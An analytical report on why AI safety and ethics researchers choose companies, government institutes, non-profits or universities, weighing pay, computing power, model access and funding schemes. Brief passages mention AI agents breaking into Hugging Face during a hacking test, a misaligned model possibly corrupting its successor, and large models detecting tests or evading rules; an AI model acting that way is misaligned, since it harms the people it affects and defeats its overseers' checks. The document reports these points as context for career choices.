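High pay can cause problems for companies that use their mission to recruit. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese article by 新智元 on the competition for AI talent, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money. Sceptics could take this as a sign that pay matters most even at a company known for its concern about safety. But a university has less reason to worry about applicants who only want to get rich, because the few people who accept its salary are likely to care about the work.

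### Which experiments need a lot of computing power

Sceptics cite pay, and they also argue that university researchers can't run the experiments that matter. Whether this is true depends on the experiment.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations needed to train a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the training in about three and a half days.

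Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 50,000 times as many operations. The same chip would need about 475 years. A company with 1,000 of these chips could do it in six months.

Safety researchers need this kind of computing power when they want to change how a large model learns. To test whether a model is safer if its training text contains nothing about dangerous chemistry, they have to train one model with that material and another without it, then repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the result holds. They also need it to study whether long trial-and-error training teaches a model to deceive people, because the model must attempt each task many times. Simulating thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can also take a lot of computing power, even without any training.

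Many other safety experiments begin with a finished model whose weights are public. A researcher might train a model with 7 billion parameters on an extra 10 million tokens of bad advice to see whether its behaviour gets worse in other ways. By the same rule of thumb, this would take one chip about 18 minutes. A small team can also study the inner workings of a modest-sized model, or pay a company for access to a larger one and send it test questions. Some mathematical safety research needs no special hardware at all.

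Most AI ethics research needs little computing power. A philosopher working on consent or a lawyer studying liability needs a salary and a library. Interviewing people who were refused loans by an algorithm takes a lot of staff time but almost no computing. Questions about training are the exception. Someone testing whether different data would have made a large model less biased has the same computing costs as the safety researcher.

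### What companies and universities have

Fortune (January 2024) reported that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's top AI chips, and described such chips as a big draw for researchers. That number is almost three years old, and companies have kept adding computing capacity since.

Berkeley's CHAI is a useful comparison because the size of its computing grant, about $1.13 million, is public. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per top chip, the whole grant would buy 37, with nothing left to pay anyone to maintain them. Those chips would need almost 13 years to train the 100-billion-parameter model described above. In theory, 350,000 chips could do it in half a day.

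The comparison is a little unfair to Berkeley, because Berkeley has other computers and Meta needs most of its chips to run products for billions of people. A fairer measure would be the computing power available to each researcher. Zuckerberg claims that Meta leads on this and that it helps with hiring. He said in an interview quoted by Windows Central that new recruits ask for "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", the chips used for AI. He has a reason to say so, since it makes his recruits sound less interested in money.

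Some professors give the same reason, however. Anca Dragan, the CHAI faculty member who went to Google DeepMind, wanted the data, computing power and budget needed for safety research on the most advanced models, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on how AI companies are draining universities. Her case supports the sceptics more strongly than Hinton or Uber does, because she already worked on safety and moved to do more of it.

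Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, expects that most colleagues who take leave to work at AI companies will stay there. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 reports Gonzalez's explanation that after using a company's resources, it would be very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who have little equipment. If Gonzalez is right, computing power affects whether researchers return to universities as well as whether they leave.

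Academic laboratories independently developed about 65 percent of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but less than 10 percent by the 2020s, according to 爱范儿. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson showed in *Science* in 2023 that industry increasingly dominated both the resources that go into AI research and the results.

University researchers can still build sizeable models, such as Apertus and a Stanford doctoral student's Marin 32B. The student's supervisor, Sanmi Koyejo, left for Meta in July 2026. Projects like these usually depend on outside computing power, such as a national supercomputer, which a new ethics centre can't count on.

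Companies now use computing power to speed up their researchers' ordinary work as well. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, cite an OpenAI estimate that AI agents do 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour by its median researcher. They add that OpenAI's staff use models months ahead of those available to the public. A university researcher whose experiments need little computing power may still fall behind someone with that much help. Chandar and Frazier have stayed in academia despite knowing this.

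### Whether cheap research is enough

One reply to the sceptics is that a centre can choose research that needs little computing power. A thousand of the 18-minute experiments would take one chip less than two weeks. Akcigit and colleagues also think universities are well placed to do long-term research on safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons. This is a sensible division of labour, though their pay data don't test the claim.

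A large part of the field doesn't need computing power on Meta's scale. This includes centres that study how courts use AI or test published models for bias, and groups that develop mathematical theories of safe learning.

The argument that researchers can work with small models is less convincing for research on the most capable models. A safety method that works on a model with 7 billion parameters may fail on one a hundred times larger, which might detect that it is being tested or find a way around a rule. Researchers can do the early work on small models, but someone eventually has to test the method on a large one, and at present that will often be a company.

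Researchers whose work needs little computing power may also leave universities. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his field's most prestigious award in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. Mathematicians and economists can usually do excellent work without thousands of chips, so a shortage of computing power at their universities probably doesn't fully explain these moves.

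Some company engineers would find research that uses little computing power a poor use of their skills. Someone who has spent five years learning to train models across thousands of chips might care deeply about safety and still not want a job where the largest experiment uses eight chips. A centre would do better to recruit people who are good at designing small experiments or no longer want to run large ones.

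A centre with limited money also has to choose between raising pay and buying computing power. $300,000 would give ten postdocs a substantial raise for a year, but it would buy only ten chips at $30,000 each, too few to impress researchers from Meta. Raising salaries looks like the better use of the money for most centres, especially as AI researchers ranked access to computing power low in a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

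## The case that the most useful safety work is done inside companies

Anca Dragan moved from Berkeley to Google DeepMind to do more safety research. When a university appeals to purpose to recruit researchers with that aim, it can give them more reason to choose a company. The more they worry about harm from advanced AI, the more reason they have to work where people are building it, and the company salary is a further attraction.

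### Access, decisions and speed

The argument starts with frontier companies' access to models that outsiders can't study. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models. One, known as Model 2, was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5, and Anthropic used it only internally.

Testing a model only after a company releases it may also be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. While only staff are using it, a misaligned model (one with aims its makers didn't intend) might also try to corrupt its successor. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion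 because it wants to become an "embedded" evaluator with an employee's level of access, but its point about timing is sound.

Companies also choose the training data, the safeguards and the release date. An employee who finds a problem can take it to the people who make those decisions, while a professor with the same finding can publish it, but those people may not read it.

Finally, a company can use a new method straight away. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its staff mentor outside researchers. One fellow developed a method that uses only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It became a key part of the safeguards for Anthropic's more capable models.

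That example is better evidence about speed than about access. According to Anthropic's advertisement for the programme, its fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces. A university team could therefore perhaps have developed something similar, but it would have been much less likely to have a mentor whose employer needed the method.

Working inside a company doesn't guarantee influence over it. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that most people at AI companies mean well but face constant market pressure to put speed before caution. He was also uneasy that safety work at a company can speed up AI progress as a whole. A technique that makes a model more reliable usually also makes it easier to sell.

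The argument is weaker for much of AI ethics research. Researchers who want to make a product fairer may well achieve more as employees, but early access to the product is of little use to those who think the company shouldn't sell it at all.

### Work that outsiders can't do

MATS Research, a non-profit that trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It reported that frontier companies treat safety research and implementation as different jobs. Researchers test new ideas, and implementers build those ideas into products. Implementers must make sure that a change that reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to the report, implementation "cannot be studied outside frontier labs".

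For most implementation, the most useful safety work is probably done inside companies. A university team can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests and then check whether the model has become worse at coding, but it can't find out how the same change would interact with a company's private training data, monitoring systems and millions of users.

But companies fill most implementation jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. A new PhD who joins a company to reduce harm is therefore more likely to do research, some of which could be done elsewhere. The argument from access is strongest for experienced engineers who already work at a frontier company. An academic centre would struggle to hire these engineers, and in some cases it may be right not to try.

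MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Some of the people it interviewed also recruit for AI companies and might be inclined to think company work is special. Still, universities should be encouraged that most of the technical organisations expected people who can invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. For now, these organisations mainly want people who can move quickly on an existing research plan.

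### Where graduates of safety programmes work

If researchers find the argument persuasive, many graduates of safety training programmes should be joining companies. MATS's *We build the field of AI safety*, which gives the latest official figures, reports that of the programme's more than 700 alumni since 2021, 79 percent now work in AI safety and security and 10 percent have founded a safety organisation. It doesn't divide them by employer, so the 79 percent could include OpenAI engineers, doctoral students and civil servants.

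The proportion seems steady. In an earlier advertisement, when it had trained about 450 people, MATS reported a figure of 80 percent for those who finished before 2025.

An older MATS survey gives more detail about alumni's work but doesn't separate companies from other employers. In 2024, 49 percent of the 72 alumni who replied were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. That group included company safety staff. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on making AI more capable. However, fewer than half of the alumni replied, and according to an analysis of a later MATS survey, engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer.

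Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company full-time to work on safety. If all 200 had finished the fellowship, that would be at least 70 people.

These fellows had applied to a programme at Anthropic, so many of them probably already wanted to work there, and their choices are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general prefer. But those choices suggest that a fellowship works well as a long job interview when the host has jobs to offer. Berkeley's CHAI runs internships of about the same length, but a university centre could rarely hire a third of its interns.

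### How many people and papers there are

Seventy people is a lot in this field, which one 2025 estimate put at about 600 full-time researchers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical areas such as policy. The estimate was based on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and some guesswork. It counted 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but a reader thought the team had more than 40. MATS now says that a few thousand people work on AI safety full-time worldwide, which may reflect growth, a broader definition or both.

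Published papers suggest that much more safety research happens outside the best-known organisations than their staff lists imply. For a 2026 count, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The share it classified as being about AI safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

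The count also covered links to a list of safety organisations and funders, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 (16 percent) had a detected link to at least one of them. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link.

This is good evidence that frontier companies do not do most safety research, but much weaker evidence about who does the most useful research. Across all eight years, the largest category was interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 657 papers. Only nine papers were about control, although it is a major concern at the companies. The count also left out reports and blog posts, where safety researchers publish a good deal.

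The 150 is also a minimum, because the search could miss a funder thanked deep in an appendix. Not every unlinked paper came from a university, and some may have come from companies that weren't on the list.

Many of these studies are possible because developers have released open models. Work inside companies also sometimes helps outsiders study models. For example, Anthropic's fellows released a tool for tracing some of the steps a model takes towards an answer, and Anthropic says outside researchers have used it on other models.

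### Criticism from outside, with the company's permission

A professor can criticise a company in public, but the criticism may be easy to dismiss if the company has private evidence. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, has tried to solve this problem by asking companies for access.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR made this criticism in public, though an Anthropic employee could have made it internally.

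Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only some wording and minor points in response to Anthropic's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously.

METR had more access for its next review, which concerned the risk that AI could automate AI research. Anthropic could still remove private information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether the missing material affected the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

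Outside reviews can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, then updated its review to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people with bad intentions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. The company in effect concedes that public information isn't enough for a proper assessment, which supports the argument from access. But the arrangement also means that a researcher can get this kind of access without joining the staff.

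Critics doubt that such arrangements are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

These are serious objections, and a law requiring access would resolve the last one. Even so, METR can see things that a company employee can't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the pilot. Very few people at any one of these companies would know how the other three manage those risks.

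### What government institutes and non-profits offer

The British government set up AISI in 2023, and it is now probably the most attractive public employer for safety researchers. It has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of them gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty".

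This is some of the best evidence that purpose can matter more than money. The word "many" is vague, and a tour of duty is temporary, but these people had job offers from companies, which most recruits to ethics centres seem to lack.

AISI pays less than the companies but more than most universities. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. American professors average $155,000, and they tend to earn more than British ones. A postdoc moving to AISI could get a substantial raise and still feel that the job was public service.

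AISI also has access that a university would find hard to match. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but held it back from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, when an academic journal might still have been looking for a reviewer.

Results can also reach companies quickly. Xander Davies, who chose the AI Security Institute (AISI) over a technology job in San Francisco, leads a team that recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells companies what it finds so that they can fix it. For researchers who care more about policy, AISI promises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement.

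AISI has limits that might put off a recruit. The New York Times reports that it has no regulatory power, doesn't learn how companies train their top models, and keeps much of its research private. A professor has more freedom to publish. But few other governments could match AISI's offer, because it is unusually well funded for a government institute. It has £360 million in backing, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

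Academic centres compete with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for some of the same people. AISI says its leaders have run teams at the University of Oxford as well as at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But its Alignment Project also offers grants and cloud computing to researchers who stay elsewhere. The UK government describes the project as a way to bring in money from other governments, charities and companies.

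People who leave AISI may be easier for universities to attract, at least part-time. Jade Leung, who previously worked at OpenAI, stepped back from her full-time job as AISI's chief technology officer in September for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

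Non-profits recruit from companies too. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, previously worked at OpenAI, where Irving had hired her. Non-profits can also create research jobs without a university department's approval. MATS has a new residency for senior researchers that pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits and computing power, so even its lowest salary matches that of an average American professor. But the residency lasts only 6 to 24 months, so it is no more secure than a postdoc.

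### Irving's argument for leaving companies

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to fit better at a company. He later called this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), which he wrote as he prepared to leave the institute.

Irving still thinks some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs trial-and-error training at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models. But people at companies easily come to believe that only this research matters, which Irving attributes partly to culture and "a dose of groupthink". He says this leaves company safety teams pursuing a narrow range of strategies.

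Irving went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Asked whether worried researchers were wrong to work at AI companies instead of in government, he said that on the margin they were "in fact wrong, and many of them should leave and join governments". He meant the next few people to move, and thought it would probably be bad if everyone left the companies at once.

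His main reason is diminishing returns. If every doubling of a safety team adds the same amount of value, one more person would add about ten times as much to a team of 10 as to a team of 100. Someone on the larger team would need to be roughly ten times as effective there, because of better access or faster adoption, to justify staying.

Whether this favours the AI Security Institute depends on which teams are small. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, which is more than the 2025 estimate for Google DeepMind's safety team. Company teams have probably grown since, and Irving was comparing companies in general with governments in general. But a researcher who took his reasoning literally might choose a smaller country's institute or a university centre with a handful of staff.

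Irving's other reasons apply only to governments. AISI can work with national security agencies and advise ministers directly. It can also get a hearing abroad, because governments sometimes listen only to other governments, as Irving told 80,000 Hours. AISI would present research by METR or Apollo alongside its own, and officials took that research more seriously than if those groups had presented it alone.

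He has a stake in this, having recruited for AISI and then co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that will need its own researchers. But he has also worked at two frontier companies and knows what he is telling people to give up.

He recommended governments and non-profits as alternatives and didn't mention universities. His case for independent research would also apply to a university centre, and Resolution's plans include learning theory, complexity theory and philosophy, which universities have studied for decades. But Irving started a new organisation for this work. One of his co-founders, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured university post to do alignment research at another non-profit.

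## The case that universities offer too few suitable posts

Murfet had a tenured post to give up, but many researchers who would like one never get an offer, because universities create few permanent jobs in AI. A centre with an attractive mission and tolerable pay might still recruit hardly anyone because it has no suitable jobs to offer.

### Too few jobs or too few applicants

The fullest version of this argument is in *AI Faculty Shortages*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). American universities seemed to have too few people to teach AI, and CSET thought the most likely cause was that they hadn't created enough posts, though it couldn't prove it. It considered two other explanations. Policymakers usually blamed companies for poaching professors, and another possibility was that new PhDs had lost interest in academic careers.

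Nobody keeps a register of AI professors, so CSET mostly used figures for computer science as a whole, taken from the Computing Research Association's annual survey of more than 140 American departments. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of students in those departments tripled, from 60,661 to 182,262, while the number of faculty rose by only 43 percent, from 4,363 to 6,230. The number of tenure-track faculty, whose jobs are more secure, rose by just 27 percent, while the number of full-time teachers outside the tenure track roughly tripled.

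CSET found that universities had no more trouble filling posts after companies began spending heavily on AI around 2012. Since 2008, departments had generally filled 70 to 80 percent of their tenure-track vacancies within a year. If companies were hiring away too many academics, or if PhDs no longer wanted to be professors, posts should have become harder to fill. Searches in AI seem to have gone better than most. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that AI, data mining and machine learning made up about 18 percent of open posts in 2019 but 26 percent of hires.

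Companies hired professors away from universities, but not at a rising rate. Each year from 2003 to 2020, between 11 and 18 percent of departing professors went to industry, while more retired or moved to another university. In a 2020 survey of 105 departments, more had hired faculty from industry (38 percent) than had lost faculty to it (32 percent).

CSET also surveyed 254 people with AI doctorates. About 74 percent were at least somewhat likely to consider an academic career, compared with 68 percent for a large company. Another survey found that 71 percent of 398 AI doctoral students were interested in a research post at a university and 90 percent in research at a company. Yet the number of new computer science PhDs who took academic jobs stayed between about 170 and 260 a year for two decades, even as companies hired many more. A fixed supply of university jobs would produce that pattern.

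But it is easy to say you would consider a job, and none of these people were weighing an actual salary offer when they answered. The vacancy figures also don't show who filled the posts. If a department's first four choices go to Google and the fifth accepts, the search counts as successful. Hiring a professor from another university also counts, even though it leaves a vacancy there, as CSET acknowledges. In a survey of 111 AI researchers and university leaders by Times Higher Education and Microsoft, 89 percent found it difficult or very difficult to recruit and keep AI staff. Both sets of figures could be right if departments usually hire someone, but often not the person they wanted.

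The data also stop in 2020, before the past few years of bidding for AI researchers. The payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues, which includes many junior researchers as well as professors, did find more people leaving universities over time.

### Whether the argument applies to ethics and safety centres

CSET was writing about teaching, but most ethics and safety centres want researchers, and these aims can conflict. In the departments CSET studied, the number of students per faculty member rose from about 14 to 29 in nine years. A department head with one new post might well prefer someone who will teach machine learning to 300 undergraduates over someone who studies deception in AI models and wants a light teaching load. CSET warns that research money can make a teaching shortage worse, because professors with large grants sometimes use them to pay for release from teaching.

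The shortage of posts is probably more serious for philosophers, who get fewer company offers, than for computer scientists. A permanent job in AI ethics at a good university would attract many strong applicants. The argument is much weaker for experienced company engineers. CSET's surveys covered doctoral students and people with doctorates in AI, and someone who has spent eight years at Google may have stopped thinking about professorships.

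Cost is an obvious reason why centres don't create more permanent posts. Stanford requires at least $8 million to endow a professorship, including start-up money, so five would need at least $40 million. Open Philanthropy's second five-year grant to Berkeley's CHAI would have paid for one professorship at that price.

Computer science departments have a similar problem. Their professors cost more than those in the humanities, so a university with a rigid budget has to find new money or take it from another subject. It may also be wary of hiring during a boom. Student interest in computer science has risen and collapsed before, as CSET points out, and a university can't easily dismiss tenured professors when students go elsewhere. AI ethics is popular with donors now, but a university that appoints a 35-year-old professor of it may be committed for 30 years.

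### Why an ordinary post suits a company researcher badly

Even when a centre has a vacancy, a company engineer who has spent years testing models for dangerous behaviour may have few publications to show the selection committee, and referees at the company may not be free to describe the engineer's confidential work.

The committee may also want evidence that the applicant can raise money. Oxford's new BOLD Lab, a government-funded AI laboratory, has invited people from frontier companies to apply for its fellowships. Yet the University of Oxford's *BOLD Fellow* (2026) asks for someone with "primary responsibility for a programme of independent funded research projects". A company researcher may have run a larger project than any professor in the department without ever applying for a grant, because the company paid for it.

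An engineer hired from industry will have to learn to apply for grants. In the United States, a federal commission on AI concluded that the National Science Foundation would have to double its budget for basic AI research just to fund the very best proposals it received. Many good applications therefore fail, and each takes weeks to write. Someone used to asking a manager for more chips may find this frustrating.

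A fixed-term post makes it even harder to get a grant. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, lets fixed-term staff lead one of its AI fellowships only if their contract lasts longer than the project. A newcomer with a three-year contract couldn't lead a three-year project, so the rule may exclude the people who most need a grant to stay in a university.

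Teaching loads can also make university posts less attractive. In a 2018 survey that CSET cites, more than 90 percent of American computer science departments reported having too few faculty. Existing staff had growing workloads and less time for research. Some engineers would love to teach, but few would enjoy preparing two new courses in the same year they are trying to start a research group.

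University hiring is also slow. American departments generally advertise in the autumn for jobs that start the following autumn. An employee who becomes unhappy with a company in January could join a non-profit by March, months before most departments advertise their next post.

Promotion rules cause problems after researchers are hired, especially in ethics. A study of a hiring algorithm might need a computer scientist, a lawyer and a philosopher. The computer scientist's department may value papers at the main machine-learning conferences, the lawyer's may want long law review articles, and the philosopher's may expect single-author work. A joint paper at a fairness conference could therefore do little to help any of them get tenure, even if it is their best work.

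A centre can fix some of these problems without much money. It can reduce teaching for the first two years, pay someone to help with grant applications, and treat software or a safety evaluation as seriously as a paper. It usually can't change the tenure rules, because the department and the university set them.

### Cuts to American research funding

CSET wanted the US government to spend more on university research and to help universities hire. In early 2025 the government did roughly the opposite, freezing some grants, cancelling others, and cutting off millions of dollars to particular universities.

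That March, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun and Daniela Scur asked 916 doctoral students and postdocs how they felt about their careers and how they had felt six months earlier. Agarwal summarises the results for the Association of American Universities in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*. The share who thought they were likely to stay in academia fell from 66 to 44 percent, and the share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States fell from 93 to 72 percent.

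People who are angry about the present may remember the past as better than it was. The economists checked for this by comparing the answers with those that about a quarter of respondents had given in phone interviews before the end of 2024. A bigger problem here is that all 916 respondents worked in biomedical laboratories, which depend heavily on federal grants. AI ethics and safety centres get much of their money from private donors, so the cuts may have affected their staff less.

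Even a centre funded by a donor can be affected by federal cuts, because federal grants may pay for its professors' doctoral students. Agarwal reports that uncertainty over funding led to a 15 percent drop in doctoral admissions at major American research universities. Universities that are losing federal money are also less likely to create permanent posts. CSET's 2020 finding that young researchers still wanted academic careers may now be too optimistic.

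### Money for permanent posts

The most direct remedy is for a government to pay for professorships. In the Netherlands, government agencies have worked with companies such as Philips and ASML to create 50 AI professorships. The US National Science Foundation has paid for new faculty in quantum computing and space science, and CSET suggests doing the same for AI.

CSET also favors grants for academics who left for industry and want to return. The National Science Foundation had at least one such scheme for tenure-track posts, but it covered chemistry, bioengineering, and environmental and transport systems. CSET wanted the foundation to evaluate the scheme and extend it to computer science if it worked. That caution is sensible, given what happened after the US National Institutes of Health doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003. The increase drew many people into biomedical research, and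 many of them lost their grants and career prospects when the budget stopped growing.

### Turing AI Fellowships

Britain has relied more on fellowships. The Turing AI Fellowships began in 2019, and the strand for world-leading researchers aimed "to retain and recruit" them, according to *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*. Because keeping a professor who might otherwise have gone to Google counts as a success under that aim, the scheme is hard to judge as a way of hiring from companies. The fellows listed in Research Live's *Five Turing AI fellowships named* include Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge and Mirella Lapata of Edinburgh, who were already professors at those universities. Ghahramani had also been chief scientist at Uber, but Cambridge didn't need a fellowship to recruit him.

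In November 2026, UKRI (2026) announced 20 more fellows with over £39 million in funding. Seventeen are Pioneer fellows, who apply AI to another subject. Applicants to this scheme can show leadership by having managed a research group outside academia, but the scheme is meant for established researchers "without a background in core AI research" (UKRI, 2025), so most people who have managed such a group at an AI company are ineligible.

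The other three are Global fellows, whose terms are much closer to what a company researcher might accept. Each can receive up to £4.5 million over up to five years to move to Britain and build a team, according to UKRI's *Turing AI Global Fellowships*. The government's grant listing, also called *Turing AI Global Fellowships*, encourages people from industry to apply and allows joint positions, provided the fellow is employed by a British academic institution.

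Applicants must have lived outside the UK for at least two years. That rules out anyone at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, who could otherwise join a university without moving house. The rule makes sense if the aim is to bring talent into the country, but it doesn't help a British centre hire from a nearby company.

UKRI lists the new fellows by university and project, which gives little indication of how many left company jobs. The projects it highlights include work on neutrino detectors, work on a million handwritten wills, and a search for dark matter that should also make AI more trustworthy. The Global fellows have until February 2027 to start, so it is too early to know whether they will stay.

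### The £60 million laboratories

The British government has also tried to create university laboratories that feel more like companies. In June 2026 UKRI announced two, with up to £60 million between them. University College London (UCL) leads one, SOFAIR, which will develop open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware. Oxford leads the other, BOLD, with UCL and Imperial College London as partners. BOLD is looking for new ways for AI systems to learn.

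Neither is an ethics or safety centre, although BOLD's director, Jakob Foerster, wants AI that is "better aligned with human needs". BOLD is still a useful test of whether better posts attract company researchers, because it is openly trying to recruit them. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026) describes an ideal applicant who has done great work at a frontier lab since finishing a doctorate and now thinks "it's time to aim higher".

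BOLD planned to hire up to 12 fellows, with full academic freedom and a say in how the laboratory is run. For its first 18 months, it has 3 million chip-hours on Isambard, a national supercomputer, enough to keep about 230 chips running day and night. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would need about 4.2 million chip-hours, so BOLD couldn't train it with that allocation, but it could train the 1-billion-parameter model about 36,000 times. If BOLD reaches its target of 5,000 top chips, it could train the larger model in about five weeks. BOLD's computing resources are far better than CHAI's cluster and make many more experiments possible.

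The employment terms are much less impressive. The posts last 12 months and pay £65,336 to £84,663, though the University of Oxford wants senior researchers who are recognised authorities in their fields. In October, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a permanent post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000. Even the highest-paid BOLD fellow would earn over £11,000 less than the bottom of that range.

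The contracts are probably short because Oxford can't responsibly promise five-year jobs with money it may not get. Each laboratory received only about £8 million at first, and UKRI planned to release the rest after an assessment in the autumn. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the original call for proposals, set a target of settling the outcome by the start of February 2027. ELLIS says BOLD is exploring extensions and arrangements for more senior people, but an engineer with children would want a firmer commitment before resigning.

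The fellowships might work better for people who don't have to resign. BOLD would also like to host researchers on sabbatical, and a year in Oxford with lots of computing power is very appealing if they can return to their old jobs afterwards. But a centre that wants researchers to stay should not count these visitors as recruits.

Applications to BOLD closed in mid-September 2026, so any fellows are still in their first year and BOLD can't yet have shown that it keeps the people it hires from companies. A fair test would count how many of the 12 fellows came directly from company jobs, and how many were still at a university two years after their first contract ended. It should also count founders separately, because UKRI hopes BOLD will be "a breeding ground for commercial spin-outs", and the government could see a fellow leaving to start a company as a success even though the university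 would lose a researcher.

In the original call, UKRI made one promising suggestion about pay, which was that outside partners could endow professorships or add to academic salaries. UKRI also expected staff to move temporarily between the laboratory and its partners, in both directions. A top-up of £60,000 would make a BOLD salary competitive with the AI Security Institute's. For an ethics centre, however, it would matter a great deal whether the money came from a company it studies.

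### Nvidia's gift of computing power

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised British AI safety researchers computing power worth $250 million. According to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), researchers will use it partly to test AI agents and find ways to reduce the risks. Carrillo reported in Imperial's student newspaper that the computing power is worth $50 million a year for five years and that those who will benefit include BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial (*NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, 2026).

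At an illustrative price of $2.50 for an hour on a top chip, $50 million buys 20 million hours a year. That is ten times BOLD's current yearly allocation on Isambard, though several institutions will share those hours. This could remove an obstacle for researchers who stay at companies because they need large experiments.

Nvidia's $250 million commitment to U.K. AI safety research gives universities a great deal of computing capacity, but it won't create any posts by itself because it doesn't include grant payments that could cover salaries (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). At Stanford's prices, $250 million in cash would endow 31 professorships. Nvidia would probably never have given that much cash, though, since it makes the chips and can supply them for less than customers pay.

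Company employees cannot apply for any of this directly, so any effect on recruitment will depend on how the universities use the gift. Imperial had given no details of the projects or departments involved when Carrillo wrote in late October. A centre could use its share to make an advertised job more attractive, or move money it had set aside for computing into salaries. If it does neither, the gift will mostly help people who already have posts.

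### Two American programmes

Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, runs AI2050, a fellowship programme for work on hard problems in AI, including safety and AI's effects on society. It mainly supports researchers who already have an academic or non-profit post. A fellowship can give a professor more time and freedom, but an engineer at a company would first have to find a university job.

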